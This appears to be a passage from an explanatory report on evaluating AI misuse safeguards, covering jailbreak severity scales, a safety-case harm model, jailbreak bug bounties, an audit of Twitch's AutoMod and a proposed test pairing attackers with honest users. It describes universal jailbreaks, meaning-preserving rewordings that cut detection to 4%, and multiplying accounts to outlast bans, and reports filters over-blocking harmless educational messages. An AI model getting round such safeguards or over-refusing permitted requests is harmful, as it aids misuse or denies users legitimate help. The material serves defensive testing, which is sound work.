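- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of it. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work scores 0.

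The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless database exercise from common tutorials is CJS-0.

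Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would get a high rating because the attacker would gain a great deal. One that did so today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Measuring severity this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes ratings harder to compare over time. A jailbreak of one company's system can be rated less severe just because competitors release better tools. Anyone tracking a filter's progress should therefore date each rating and report how often attackers succeed.

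Severity scores also partly reflect effort. According to Anthropic, a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower on ease of weaponization. If testers multiply the severity score by the chance of success per attempt, they count the retries twice.

The Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could produce the same results. But that rating relies on Anthropic's own tests, and CNAS reports that the severity was still disputed in late June. CNAS recommends that government agencies reproduce and rate reported jailbreaks.

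CNAS suggests a different set of axes, including whether a jailbreak works for only one message, a whole conversation or long tasks the model carries out on its own. This distinction would help test stateful filters, because an attacker who gets one answer may still fail to finish a project. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

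### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much harm a filter prevents. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

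Experts first write a set of requests that someone would need answered to carry out a harmful project. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the company records how many each tester gets answered over time. The company scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

The testers keep their accounts during the main test, because constant bans would waste their time. Instead, the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

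The company then estimates the yearly harm:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* is the damage from each success, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards delay success:

*p*with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*without(*r*/*Q*)

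Without safeguards, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. *E*(*r*) is the extra time the testers needed to get past the safeguards.

Suppose a project needs 300 answers from an AI model, and a novice can get ten a day without safeguards. The project then takes 30 days, or 90 if getting past safeguards adds another 60. Suppose also that 20 people try each year, half are willing to spend 30 days, a tenth are willing to spend 90, and 5% of finished projects succeed. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.1. If 0.05 a year would have succeeded without the model, the safeguards cut the number of successes the model adds from 0.45 a year to 0.05.

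The same approach gives a deadline for repairs. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because new projects took time to finish, so a company that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would act in time. The researchers chose one month arbitrarily, and it would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days.

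The calculation assumes that testers are better than attackers at getting past the filter, and it relies on experts' guesses about how many people would try. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The model doesn't cover skilled groups with large budgets, or harms that need only a few answers. Its formula has no term for honest users, so a company could always lower the estimated risk by blocking more.

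### Bug bounties

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, and suggest a bug bounty as one way to do it. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws, which attracts people with methods its own testers may not know.

Anthropic ran a public jailbreak challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, participants had to pass eight levels by getting answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, an average of about 900 each. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

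The share of chats the system blocked would be a poor summary of this result, because one universal jailbreak matters more than hundreds of thousands of failed attempts. A bounty that pays nobody doesn't prove the system is safe either, because the most capable people may not take part, and someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to use or sell it. Clymer and colleagues' imagined company also buys jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them.

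Companies can also run bounties before they release a filter. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites researchers to look for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that the company hasn't yet deployed publicly. The company can then fix those flaws before attackers can use them.

### An audit without the company's help

Outsiders can also test a filter without an invitation. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, a tool for moderating live chat on the video platform Twitch. They set up streams that nobody else could see and sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text. One automated account sent the comments, another recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded AutoMod's decisions and reasons.

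At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages. It relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. When the researchers added slurs to 110 hateful messages it had missed, AutoMod blocked all of them. In some tests, small changes that kept a message's meaning cut detection from 100% to as little as 4%.

AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, a use that Twitch's rules allow. It flagged 89.5% of these messages at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. On the main collections, making the filter stricter barely increased the amount of hate it caught.

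To test whether AutoMod's decisions depended on earlier messages, Shukla and colleagues sent it 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. They then mixed the same messages with 100 harmless ones, and it blocked the same 35. Changing the order made no difference either. AutoMod therefore seems to judge each message alone and give it the same verdict every time.

Twitch's account system was harder to get past. It repeatedly banned the researchers' automated accounts, even though these stayed within its rate limits, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. They sent about 300,000 messages, or roughly 10,000 per developer account. This average gives a rough idea of how much probing one account allowed, though the researchers think anti-fraud measures, not the content of the messages, triggered the bans.

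This audit covered hate speech in English, not requests to an AI model, but its design would work for other filters. Companies could make such audits easier by giving approved researchers accounts exempt from bans and telling them when an ordinary user would have been banned, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for their testers.

### A test that strictness alone cannot pass

A filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on resistance to attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that avoids this problem by measuring how well models both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A test of repeated attempts also needs honest people who get blocked, reword their requests and try again. It could work like this:

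1. Before the test, the company decides what counts as a harmful success, how many attempts and accounts each attacker gets, and what share of honest users it is willing to penalize.
2. It tests the whole service, with the same randomness, notices and account rules that real users face.
3. It pays skilled attackers to adapt over days or weeks, and gives them a bonus for avoiding flags.
4. It recruits honest users with real tasks in the same subjects, such as pharmacists, biologists and security engineers. When the filter blocks them, they do whatever they normally would, whether that is rewording the request, explaining it or giving up.
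5. Reviewers who don't know which group a conversation came from judge the answers and rate any harmful ones for severity.
6. The company reports the results for both groups after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, including accounts lost and the uncertainty in each figure.
7. It repeats the test whenever it changes the filter, and includes earlier jailbreaks to check that they still fail.

Suppose the company decides in advance that at most 5% of honest users may fail to get an answer and at most 0.2% may lose their accounts. Three imaginary filters get these results:

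| Filter | Attackers who succeed within 100 attempts | Honest users who never get an answer | Honest users who lose their accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict | 2% | 30% | 8% |
| Precise | 4% | 3% | 0.1% |

Only the precise filter passes, even though it lets the most attackers succeed. If 4% is too many for a subject as dangerous as biological weapons, the company has to improve the filter or restrict the subject to verified users. It shouldn't quietly relax the limits it set for honest users.

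The half of the test that uses honest users needs many of them. If none of 200 honest users loses an account, the true rate of wrongful bans could still be 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest users with no wrongful bans.

Companies can cheaply estimate how often a new filter would make a first mistake by running it on real traffic without acting on its output, as Cunningham and colleagues did. But users won't reword their requests in response to a filter that doesn't block them, so the company still has to recruit people to find out what happens when they do.
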